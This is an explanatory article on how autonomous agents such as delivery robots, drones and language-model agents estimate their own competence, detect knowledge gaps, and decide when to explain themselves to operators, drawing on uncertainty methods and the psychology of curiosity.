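# Competence self-assessment and knowledge-gap detection in autonomous agents

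## What an agent can know about its own limits

Competence self-assessment is an autonomous agent's estimate of how well it can do a task under given conditions. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that uses software tools to do a long job. Its operator is the person who delegates work to it, supervises it or works beside it, and must decide whether to send it, let it work alone or take over.

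Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicines to a ward. Its map shows a clear corridor, but its camera shows a row of beds blocking it. Without self-assessment, the robot has only its plan, so it will keep trying to get through or stand still until someone comes. With self-assessment, it can detect that the view does not match its prediction and recompute its chance of arriving on time. It can then report the change to the nurse who sent it, ask her for another route, or work out whether the service lift would have been quicker.

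*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) brings together work on agents that assess their own competence from artificial intelligence, robotics and human-factors research. One line of this work, begun at the research institute SRI International, uses theories of human curiosity to identify the moments in an agent's behaviour that an operator would want explained.

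### Signal, threshold, response

Despite their differences, the systems share three steps. The agent computes a number, called the signal, from its own record or its internal estimates. It then compares the signal with a threshold. If the signal crosses the threshold, the agent explains itself, asks a person for something, or considers what would happen if it acted differently. Psychologists use a similar pair of terms for people, monitoring and control, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models.

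*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Craters damaged the robot, and dust zones disturbed its movement. Before setting out, it simulated the trip many steps ahead and stored a probability for each thing it might observe at each step, including the number of craters within sensor range. During the trip, it compared these predictions with its actual observations using the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed.

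Suppose the simulation gives a 70% chance of no craters in view at some step, 20% of one, 7% of two and 3% of three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and it drives on. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. The robot then reruns the simulation from its current position, reports its new confidence and heads for the goal with the highest confidence. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes the method more fully and tests it on live robots. In a demonstration in that paper, the operator sees the confidence as words, from "very bad" for anything under 0.25 to "very good" for 0.75 and above.

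People set two different thresholds. The 0.05 determines only when the robot looks again. The other defines a good enough outcome, such as a delivery within 60 seconds. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls this benchmark a competency standard. It may come from a user, a company policy or a design specification. The same robot can therefore be competent for one ward and not for another if their standards differ.

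### The agent's gap and the operator's gap

A knowledge gap is information that an agent or a person lacks and needs in order to act well or to understand. The robot at the blocked corridor doesn't know that the beds are there. The nurse may know about the beds because she put them there herself, but not know why the medicines are late. Once the robot learns about the beds, it can find a detour without the nurse ever learning the reason for the delay.

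An agent can be certain or unsure, and its operator can be puzzled or not, which gives four combinations to consider. Here, an agent is certain if it computes a high probability of success, and unsure if the probability it computes is low or moderate.

When the agent follows a familiar route and every obstacle is where the map shows it, the agent is certain and the operator is not puzzled, so no one needs to intervene.

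In what airline pilots call automation surprise, the pilot enters a command, the automation follows its rules exactly, and the aircraft does something the pilot did not expect. Israelsen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the aircraft's behavior and the pilot's simplified mental model of it. A check on the automation's own uncertainty would find nothing wrong, because the gap is in the pilot's understanding.

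An agent can also be unsure without its operator noticing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. The model picks answer C with an internal probability of 0.46, but a reader who sees only its fluent explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The right answer is A. In the study's experiments, with 301 participants, people overrated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations, and longer explanations raised people's confidence without any gain in accuracy. People judged better when the researchers made the wording reflect the internal probability. GPT-3.5 and the other models in the study are long out of date, but the finding about readers does not obviously depend on them.

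In the remaining case, the agent is unsure and the operator is puzzled. The delivery robot that meets unexpected craters and turns towards a different goal halfway would look erratic to anyone watching who hadn't seen its report.

The reader in the multiple-choice example feels no puzzlement, even though she does not have the number 0.46. A method that relies on people becoming curious will therefore miss her gap. Using only the agent's own estimates has a similar problem, since it will miss the pilot.

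### Where the signals come from

Most signals come out of the machinery by which an agent chooses what to do. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that picks an action in each situation. A value function estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a situation, where reward is a score that the designers attach to events. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what chance may bring, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

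Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a doughnut truck that must dodge a motorcycle gang. The truck loses 100 points for each step and 1,000 for being captured, and gains 1,000 for arriving. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a truck one safe move from its destination has a value of −100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 800. If the gang has a one-in-four chance of catching it on that move, and capture ends the run, the value drops to −100 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 1,000) = 350. Such a drop is a usable signal, and several measures of competence for game-playing agents work directly on a trained policy and its value function. But 350 is not a probability of success, and its reliability depends on the rewards and the model of the world used to calculate it.

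Other signals measure uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates both with a roulette player choosing among wheels whose odds he does not know. His ignorance of the odds is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of data or experience, and more learning can reduce it. If he watched one wheel for a year, he would know its odds very well but still could not predict the next spin because of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.

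The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. If a robot's model of the world is too simple to represent a curved corridor, the robot will keep making errors there however much data it collects. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought on such errors. One counts them as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove them within that model, while the other does not, because a better model would remove them.

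More data may also fail to reduce an agent's uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a world with two places. All the training data come from the first place, where every observation is a fair coin flip. At the second, an observation reveals a hidden bit that the agent has to predict. A million observations from the first place leave the agent's uncertainty about that bit at exactly one bit, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, the hospital robot can make ten thousand trips through the east wing without learning whether a door in the west wing is locked. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can. For an agent that has found a gap, more practice may be useless when one question to the right person would close it.

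### Gaps that leave no trace

A knowledge gap may not show up anywhere in the agent's numbers, though all this assumes that it does. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car's internal description of a situation has no feature for ambulances, so it can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, however long it trains in the simulator. When an ambulance comes up behind it on a real road, it drives on with full confidence.

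The robot's model represented craters and predicted how many there should be, so unexpected craters produced a low surprise index, which marks an observation as improbable under the model. An agent can recognise a gap in its knowledge when the world differs from something its model represents, but it needs evidence from someone else to recognise a gap where the model represents nothing.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues get that evidence from an overseer, who corrects the agent or demonstrates the task. They call a situation, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look that way to it. If the overseer judges the action directly, one "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but fifty "acceptable" labels cannot rule one out, because the next road may have an ambulance that the agent cannot tell from other vehicles.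 The agent learns from these labels to estimate where its blind spots are, and it can ask for help there. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent does perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The tests were also fairly undemanding, using two games and a program in place of the overseer.

Standard uncertainty estimates do not solve this problem. Engineers often train several copies of a network and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proved that under one form of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. When the copies fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects their random starting points. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that training can get a language model to report deliberate rule-breaking,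 but that this does not carry over to factual errors. They conjecture that the model often lacks the information needed to tell such an error from a truth.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of its probability of success can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the estimates match the actual frequencies of success. Discrimination is how reliably the agent gives higher probabilities to tasks it succeeds at than to tasks it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

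Take ten tasks, of which every agent completes the same seven.

| Agent | Estimate for the 7 successes | Estimate for the 3 failures | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Timid | 40% | 20% | No | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | Yes | 1.0 | 0 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated because it estimates 70% for every task and succeeds 70% of the time, but its estimates don't help an operator decide which three tasks to do herself. The timid agent's estimates are far too low, but their ranking would show her which three to choose. The last column gives the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, a common single score for forecasts, where lower is better. The constant agent scores better here, even though only the timid agent's estimates would help the operator choose.

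Of the two, calibration is also much easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past results can rescale the timid agent's 40% to 100% and its 20% to 0%, but no rescaling can separate ten identical estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.2 Codex, a coding agent whose reviews of its own work had an AUROC of 0.58. Rescaling reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, but that kind of rescaling doesn't change the ranking, which remained close to chance.

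When an agent's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, any threshold for withholding answers will either let through many errors or withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical for factual questions. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95. An agent that hands its doubtful tasks to a person faces the same tradeoff, and will interrupt the person with tasks it could have done correctly.

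### Methods and timing

The survey by Conlon and colleagues sorts the methods into three families by the kind of algorithm. Test-based methods use statistical tests and distance measures, for example to compare predictions with observations, as the surprise index does. They require a model that makes predictions. Learning-based methods fit a model of the agent's competence to experience or feedback. The blind-spot estimator is one of these and, as is typical of the family, it needs many examples of bad behaviour, which are dangerous to collect with a real vehicle. Knowledge-based methods reason over what experts have written down, such as the conditions that must hold before each step of a task. They are easy to question but cover only what the experts foresaw. Israelsen and colleagues combine all three in their system, and they warn that a sophisticated agent can rest on too many assumptions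 for anyone to list and check.

Timing matters for every family of methods. An estimate made before the task lets a dispatcher decide whether to send the truck, but it becomes outdated once debris falls on the road. Repeating the full calculation at every step would keep the estimate current, but it might need more computing power than a small robot has. Simple monitors of the robot's condition can run all the time, but they detect only that something is degrading, not whether the delivery will still succeed. The surprise index is a compromise in which a quick test runs throughout the task and triggers the full calculation when needed.

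Conlon and colleagues tested whether a delivery robot does better if it can reassess itself on the way, with 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles matched the robot's map, a robot that assessed itself only once, before leaving, did as well as one that could reassess, and both beat a robot that chose its goal at random. When the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge, the robot that could reassess completed significantly more deliveries than the other two. The set-up somewhat favoured this robot, because its internal model had the same dynamics as the simulator and could be wrong only about the obstacles.

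## What makes people ask why

The surprise index depends on the robot's own predictions, and the nurse waiting for the medicines may have different ones. To offer explanations unprompted, an agent needs to estimate which moments would make her ask why. Psychologists have studied the causes of curiosity since at least 1950. Their theories differ mainly in the relative weight they give to what has just happened and to what the person hopes to gain from an answer.

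### Novelty, surprise and the information gap

Much of the field goes back to Daniel Berlyne, whose experiments showed that rats and people explore what is new to them. He treated surprise and incongruity, as well as novelty, as triggers for exploration. A delivery robot is novel to a nurse who has never seen one. A nurse who expects the robot to turn left at the lifts, because it always has, is surprised when it turns right. Incongruity is a clash between things she can see at the same time, such as a screen reading "delivered" above a tray still full of medicines.

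Novelty alone does not fully explain curiosity. A television tuned to static shows a new pattern at every instant, but nobody learns anything from it. Dubey and Griffiths point out in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020) that new things need not carry information a person can use, and that people sometimes prefer the familiar.

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in her knowledge. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea of a gap to William James in 1890. Loewenstein added an account of how much the missing information is worth to the person, measured against what she wants to know. Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, recount that he compared curiosity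 to hunger, because a little knowledge increases it and enough knowledge satisfies it.

This is why a moderate gap should arouse more curiosity than a very large one. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can hardly tell what she is missing, and the answer may seem out of reach. Someone who knows nearly everything has little left to want. In Dubey and Griffiths' rendering, the theory comes down to a formula from information theory,

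curiosity = −c log c,

where c is the person's confidence, between 0 and 1, that she knows the answer. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.15 at a confidence of 0.05, rises to a peak of 0.37 at a confidence of 0.37, and falls to 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95.

In 2009, Kang and colleagues tested the prediction with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were that they knew it. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence. Participants were also more willing to wait, or to spend tokens, for answers they were more curious about. Spitzer and colleagues found the same pattern between confidence and curiosity with the same questions, and again with questions about COVID-19.

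A later version of the theory is more useful for thinking about operators. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer. If the question has never occurred to her, she has no gap in this sense and feels no curiosity, however little she knows. That describes the reader in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice example, who never thinks to ask how sure the model was. In this version, surprise helps determine how much attention a question gets, along with the question's importance and salience.

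People can also avoid asking why because they don't want to think about the answer. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) argue that people want to dwell on good news and ignore bad news, and that this can outweigh their curiosity. An operator who suspects that she caused a failure may prefer not to find out what went wrong.

### Curiosity and the future value of knowledge

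According to novelty theories, people are most curious about what they know least about, while according to the information-gap theory, they are most curious about what they partly know. Dubey and Griffiths argue that each is right in a different kind of environment. They ask what curiosity should do for someone who cannot learn everything.

Suppose that a person will meet some things again and gains something each time she responds correctly. For each thing k, let pₖ be the probability that it comes up again and cₖ the probability that she would respond correctly. The value of all her knowledge is then

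V = Σ pₖcₖ.

Her confidence grows with her exposure to the thing, hₖ, quickly at first and then more slowly: cₖ = 1 − e^(−γₖhₖ), where γₖ is larger for things that are easier to learn. She should explore whatever raises V fastest, and Dubey and Griffiths take curiosity to be the mechanism by which people approximate this. Differentiating V with respect to hₖ gives

curiosity about k ≈ pₖγₖe^(−γₖhₖ) = pₖγₖ(1 − cₖ).

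If everything is equally likely to come up again and equally easy to learn, only the last factor varies, so curiosity is highest for what she knows least, as the novelty theory holds. If things she has met often are more likely to come up again, pₖ rises with exposure while the last factor falls, and their product is highest at intermediate exposure, much as in Loewenstein's theory.

Their example is a resident of San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the weather there than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. Suppose γh is 1 for San Francisco's weather, which she has experienced, and 0 for Kakamega's, which she hasn't. The factor e^(−γh) is then 0.37 for San Francisco and 1 for Kakamega. If the two forecasts were equally likely to matter and equally easy to learn, she would be 2.7 times as curious about Kakamega. She is more curious about San Francisco only because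 she is far more likely to need its forecast, which would no longer be true if she took a job in Kakamega.

To test this, Dubey and Griffiths reused the 40 trivia questions and added a quiz with a small payment for each right answer. Before the quiz, participants could see any answer by waiting ten seconds. One group knew that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and they most often waited for answers they were moderately confident of. The other group knew that the quiz would use randomly chosen questions. Their waiting did not peak at moderate confidence, and they were about 27 percentage points less likely to wait when fully confident than when they had no confidence. The analysis covered 253 people.

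A second experiment used three games in which players had to discover key sequences of one, three or six presses. Players spent most of their practice on the three-press game. When they knew the hardest game had an 80% chance of appearing in the paid round, they spent most of their practice on that game instead.

These participants had money at stake, and many definitions of curiosity, including Loewenstein's, exclude wanting information in order to earn money. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately use the word for any information seeking, whatever the motive. The dispute matters little to someone designing an agent, because an operator who wants an explanation to do her job wants it just as much as one who is curious for its own sake.

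Usefulness also affects curiosity when people aren't paid for right answers. In both of Spitzer and colleagues' experiments, ratings of an answer's importance predicted curiosity better than ratings of confidence did. When people thought an answer was important, they were most curious at very low to moderate confidence, so a large gap in their knowledge no longer discouraged them. Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022), in *If it's important, then I'm curious*, changed how useful a topic seemed. People's curiosity about the biology of fruit flies or rats rose by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale after they read an article on the medical benefits of research into the animal, and by 0.44 points after an article that questioned those benefits. The useful article also made people feel that they understood the topic better, which accounted for part of the difference, so a further experiment compared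 articles that raised understanding by similar amounts. Interesting facts alone were not enough to influence curiosity.

### Why-questions from the internet

Most of this work concerns facts, such as the answer to a quiz question, but an operator who asks why a robot turned round wants an explanation. The psychologists Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo use the term "explanation-seeking curiosity" for the state that moves people to look for an explanation. In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), they measured what predicts it in three studies with 867 participants.

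The researchers divide the candidate triggers into backward-looking and forward-looking ones. Backward-looking triggers, such as surprise and novelty, depend on how an observation compares with what a person already believes. The researchers initially put the information gap in this group too, and measured it by asking people how confident they were that they knew the answer. Forward-looking triggers depend on what an explanation would do for the person, including how much they expect to learn, whether the answer would be useful later, and whether it would apply to other cases.

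In the first study, 195 adults each rated eight "why" questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One example was why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. Participants rated their curiosity about each question and 13 candidate triggers of that curiosity, then chose three of the eight questions to have answered. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplied the odds of choosing a question by 1.69.

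The three strongest predictors of curiosity were all forward-looking: how much a person expected to learn herself, whether there was anything to learn from the answer at all, and future usefulness. The backward-looking ratings accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity, and adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51%. For the choice of answers, the same addition raised the share only from 5% to 9%, so most of the variation in whether people actually seek an explanation remains unexplained.

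Because people had already thought all these questions worth posting, the second study, with 187 adults, added questions that hardly anyone would ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. The predictors changed little. Liquin and Lombrozo then found three clusters of ratings that rose and fell together. One concerned learning about the thing itself and included the need for expertise and the expected complexity of the answer. Another, which they call export, concerned knowledge that a person can apply to other situations. The last consisted of surprise and novelty. The information gap fell into the learning cluster, which suggests that people treat not knowing an answer as a sign that they would learn from it.

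The third study repeated the analysis with new forum questions (3a) and with questions people had posted under unfamiliar photographs (3b). One photograph showed two dogs on a snowy hill, and someone asked why only one was on a leash. The table shows how many standard deviations curiosity changes when one cluster rises by one standard deviation and the other two are held constant. The percentage is the share of variation in curiosity that each cluster accounts for by itself.

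| Study | Questions | Learning | Export | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forum questions and questions nobody asks | 0.38 (20%) | 0.37 (18%) | 0.20 (6%) |
| 3a | New forum questions | 0.45 (31%) | 0.25 (8%) | 0.22 (11%) |
| 3b | Questions about unfamiliar photographs | 0.30 (19%) | 0.19 (6%) | 0.37 (23%) |

Loewenstein's hump appeared in all the studies but was slight. Mostly, people were more curious the less confident they were of the answer. Two proposals from philosophy did poorly. According to one, a thing calls for explanation when it clashes with a person's picture of the world. According to the other, it calls for explanation when the person can easily imagine it being different. Liquin and Lombrozo caution that they measured each with a single question.

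They also expected curiosity about explanations to differ from curiosity about facts, and export and expertise to matter more for explanations. The results did not support this. In the comparison with trivia questions, expected learning was a stronger predictor of curiosity about explanations, and surprise was a stronger predictor of curiosity about facts. With the photographs, surprise mattered more for explanations and future usefulness mattered more for facts. The ratings of fact questions did not form the same three clusters, and they grouped differently in the two sets. The two kinds of curiosity may well be distinct, but these results do not show how they differ.

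The studies are correlational, and the forward-looking effects may be smaller than they appear. Each participant gave all their ratings in one sitting, and "would the answer teach you something new?" is close in meaning to "are you curious about the answer?". The experiments with fruit flies and rats give better evidence that usefulness affects curiosity, because they changed usefulness and curiosity changed with it. Expected learning has less experimental support.

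### What an agent would have to estimate

Surprise alone is a poor guide to who will want an explanation. Suppose a hospital robot spins once on the spot. A nurse is startled, but she assumes that a sensor misfired, expects to learn nothing more and goes back to work. A facilities manager has watched the robot slow down at every glass door for months, so this doesn't surprise him, but he wants to know the reason because he is about to choose doors for a new wing. An agent that uses surprise to decide when to explain itself will explain the spin to the nurse but not the slowing to the manager.

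To estimate the nurse's surprise, the robot needs a model of what she expects. To estimate what she would learn, it also needs information about what she already understands, and to estimate usefulness, it needs information about what she has to do next. The robot's own record contains little of this. A designer might approximate it with simpler facts, such as whether the situation will come up again or whether the operator must make a decision that depends on it.

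An account of why people ask why should still include surprise. Surprise and novelty formed the strongest cluster for the photographs, which are the closest of these materials to the experience of watching a machine do something unfamiliar. Experiments on people's reactions to robots are more directly relevant, and SRI's researchers later built a system around what they call "targets of curiosity".

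### Curiosity in explainable AI

Explainable AI research aims to make the workings and decisions of AI systems understandable to their users. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced curiosity to the field as something to measure. In the paper's first model of how explanation works, a user receives instruction and forms a mental model, an understanding of how the system works. Explanations during use refine this mental model, which should improve the user's performance and lead to appropriate trust, meaning that the user relies on the system where it deserves it and is wary where it does not. A second version, from the learner's perspective, adds curiosity as the motive for seeking an explanation and allows for learners who feel none.

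An explanation can also suppress curiosity. According to Hoffman and colleagues, this can happen when it gives too much detail, leaves too much unresolved, makes people self-conscious about how little they know, or comes from a system that gives them no easy way to ask questions. The user may then keep a faulty mental model. Research on children points to a similar risk. *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* (2020), a review by Liquin and Lombrozo, describes preschoolers who explored less after an adult had taught them directly. Children explored a toy for longer when an adult looked surprised by it or asked a question about it. An agent that flags a moment without explaining it might have a similar effect on an operator, though the review does not test this.

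Hoffman and colleagues wrote a checklist for people to fill in whenever they ask for an explanation. Existing questionnaires treated curiosity as a personality trait, with items such as enjoying new places, and they wanted one tied to a particular moment with a particular system. People tick all that apply from six reasons: they want to know what the system has just done, whether they understand it correctly, what it will do next, why it did not decide otherwise, what it would have done under different conditions, or what they missed when its action surprised them.

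Designers could use the answers to decide what a system's explanations should contain. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest counting the ticks to measure how deep the curiosity goes. Only one of the six reasons mentions surprise, which fits Liquin and Lombrozo's later results. None covers how much the person expects to learn or how she would use the answer, although wanting to know what the system will do next comes close.

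The checklist has little evidence behind it. In the same paper, Hoffman and colleagues tested a separate scale of satisfaction with explanations, using the judgements of 35 practitioners and a trial with eight volunteers, but presented the checklist without a comparable test. The checklist is also designed to be filled in only after someone asks for an explanation, so it gives no information about operators who needed one but never asked.

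### From trivia to the operator's work

Participants in the curiosity studies were given questions on a computer, and usually nothing more than a few cents depended on the answers. An operator has to notice that there is something to ask, often while doing other work, and getting the answer takes attention that she may need elsewhere. Ratings of curiosity about ice cubes don't measure how she decides whether an answer is worth that attention. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that most of their questions were about science and that people might respond differently if they had to come up with the questions themselves.

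The difference probably makes usefulness more important at work. Someone who wants to fix her squeaking bicycle brakes has a practical reason to ask why they squeak. Liquin and Lombrozo think it plausible that future usefulness predicts this kind of curiosity more strongly than it predicts curiosity for its own sake, but they have not tested this.

Self-reports are also a problem because people judge their own understanding badly. Liquin and Lombrozo cite experiments in which participants greatly overrated how well they understood zippers and helicopters, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these work. An operator who similarly overrates their understanding of a robot will report no curiosity about it.

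It may be better to ask how strongly a question demands an explanation than how curious people are about it. A nurse who has to account for a late dose, for example, needs the reason whether or not she is curious. In *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* (2018), Liquin and Lombrozo had people rate this demand and found that it differs from general curiosity. The ratings also predicted which answers people chose to read, and were higher when people expected a useful answer that required an expert's understanding.

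## Robots that predict when an operator will be surprised

Route planning is well suited to predicting an operator's surprise because the route she expects can be compared with the robot's on a map. Reitter, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (2015) simulating how the operator would plan the route, and explaining the robot's choice whenever it differs from the simulated one. They argued that surprised operators lose trust in a robot and start to micromanage it, which wastes the benefit of its autonomy.

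### A simulated operator

The simulation runs in ACT-R, a framework that psychologists use to build computer models of human thought. The robot first plans its own route; a standard search algorithm would find the shortest workable path. The model then plans a route between the same two points the way a person would. It picks the available straight line that brings the robot nearer to the goal, and repeats this from the end of each line until it arrives or has to backtrack. If the two routes differ, the system gives a spoken explanation.

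Suppose there are two doors, each 7 metres from the robot. The first is 4 metres from the goal in a straight line, but a table and broken glass make the trip from there 9 metres. The second is 6 metres from the goal with nothing in the way. The robot takes the second door because the total trip is 13 metres instead of 16. The simulated operator takes the first because it is nearer the goal. The system detects the difference and reports that the robot has detected the glass and planned a path around it. The human operator can accept this explanation, check it against the video feed or reject it.

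There was some evidence for the route model, since Reitter had already compared it with routes that people planned while controlling 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots, but there was none for the larger idea of predicting an operator's surprise. Reitter and colleagues planned an experiment in which 40 people would watch a robot while doing a second task that drew their eyes away. The robot would give no explanations, or give them on request, continuously, or only when the model predicted surprise. They expected only the last version to keep performance high on both tasks, but the experiment was unfinished when they published the proposal.

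A robot may also depart from the expected route without surprising anyone. *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs* uses a model in which events surprise people less when they are easier to explain. If an operator expected the robot to use the first door but can see the glass on her screen, she may not be surprised when it uses the second.

### Seven triggers for an unprompted explanation

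Researchers at SRI built agents to work in teams with people, and sometimes an agent suddenly turned away from its destination. The researchers usually suspected a fault, then discovered that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. Drawing on this experience, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues argued in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018) that an agent should anticipate when its behavior will surprise people and explain it in advance.

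They sort explanations by purpose, which they call the explanation driver. An Inform explanation answers a simple question, such as where the agent is going. A Reconcile explanation addresses a conflict between the agent's behaviour and a person's expectations. A Prime explanation gives a supervisor the information she needs to help, for example when the agent has low confidence in its best action. Prime explanations start from a gap in the agent's knowledge, while Inform and Reconcile explanations address a gap in the operator's.

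For Reconcile explanations, Gervasio and colleagues assume that the operator shares the agent's objectives and ask what a sensible person would then expect, instead of modeling the operator in detail. They call these assumptions expectation norms and derive seven triggers from them.

| Trigger | What the operator expects | Sign that the agent can look for | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
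| Historical deviation | The agent acts as it has in similar situations | The action is rare in its logs of similar situations | An engine fire has forced it to abort a rescue |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | The conditions behind the action have a low probability | It is fighting a fire it would normally leave alone, because the fire is blocking an urgent evacuation |
| Limits of human knowledge | The agent has the same information as she does | The decision depends on information she lacks | Traffic has made an odd-looking route the best one |
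| Preference violation | The agent follows the preferences people have set | The action goes against one of them | It is entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds |
| Indistinguishable effects | The agent takes the obvious option | Different options lead to similar outcomes | Fighting the two fires in either order would work equally well |
| Plan deviation | The agent keeps heading for the same target | Its direction or target changes significantly | It is diverting to a group of people it has just detected |
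| Indirect trajectory | The agent moves towards its goal | Its real destination differs from the apparent one | It has to collect equipment from a depot |

For example, a drone may be on its way to rescue Group 4 when new data show that a fire near Group 5 is growing faster than expected. The drone's planner then puts Group 5 first. This change violates the norm that a drone keeps heading for the same place, so it triggers an explanation. If the drone had only just discovered Group 5, naming the new target might be enough. But the operator already knows about both groups, so the message must also say that the growing fire is why Group 5 now comes first. If the message reaches her before the drone turns, she can keep the drone on course for Group 4 and send another to Group 5.

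Gervasio and colleagues tested unprompted explanations with four people, who watched snapshots of a fictional firefighting mission. All four found the explanations useful, but the sample is too small to establish much. Their questions may be more informative, since all four wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. The seven triggers prompt explanations of these only when something departs from the norm.

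### The self-reflection layer

The drone can explain why its plan changed only if it has recorded the reason. *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020) describes a "self-reflection layer" that keeps this record while the agent works. The document is a patent application from SRI, so it sets out a design and reports no tests.

The layer logs each task the agent adopts, changes or drops, with the reason and the circumstances. It also logs the strategies the agent considered for each task, and whether the agent classed each one as unsuitable, acceptable, preferred or selected. When several machines work together, the log includes a score for how well each machine would fit each role. Every logged action links back to the strategy and task behind it.

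A set of classifiers then checks the logged actions, each for one kind of surprise. Engineers can write a classifier as rules or train it on data. The classifier for preference violations computes what the agent would have done if it had applied the user's preferences, and flags the action if it differs. A classifier can output a yes or no, a probability, or a judgement such as "surprising to novices". If a probability exceeds a threshold, the system composes an explanation from the log.

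In the application's main example, a self-driving vehicle normally takes the same road to a destination because it is the fastest. One day a distant accident blocks that road, and the vehicle picks another. The classifier for historical deviations flags the choice. The screen shows the unexpected action (a different route), the rationale (it is faster today) and the context (the accident). The user may be able to approve or overrule the route.

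This works for an agent that chooses among strategies people have written down, but an agent with a learned policy has no such list to log. For an agent that learned to move around a grid, Gervasio and colleagues instead made small changes to its path and looked for points where a slightly different action led to a very different outcome. The method does not check whether an operator would find these points surprising.

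### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

All of these systems assume that surprised people want an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested this with 33 students and academics. A belief-desire-intention robot acts on explicit beliefs about the world, explicit goals and the plans it has adopted to reach them, so its explanations can draw on all three. Participants read at least three of six scenarios about a kitchen robot, each with an action likely to be unexpected. In the paper's running example, a user asks the robot to load some cups into the dishwasher, but it first goes to the dishwasher without them.

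The first of four hypotheses was that greater surprise makes people more likely to want an explanation. Across 120 responses, each additional point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The result supports the hypothesis, but surprise does not fully account for wanting an explanation. If the ratings entered the regression as 1 to 5, the fitted odds imply that 42% of people who were not at all surprised would still want one, compared with 89% of those at the middle of the scale.

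Wang and colleagues' other hypotheses were that people would prefer explanations that include the context of the action, single out the factors that mattered, and leave out irrelevant steps. The results supported them. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that gave only the key factors, such as the dishwasher's closed door, averaged 4.4. Adding a redundant step lowered the average to 4.1. A long account of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, and a long account of its intentions scored 3.3. Naming only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5.

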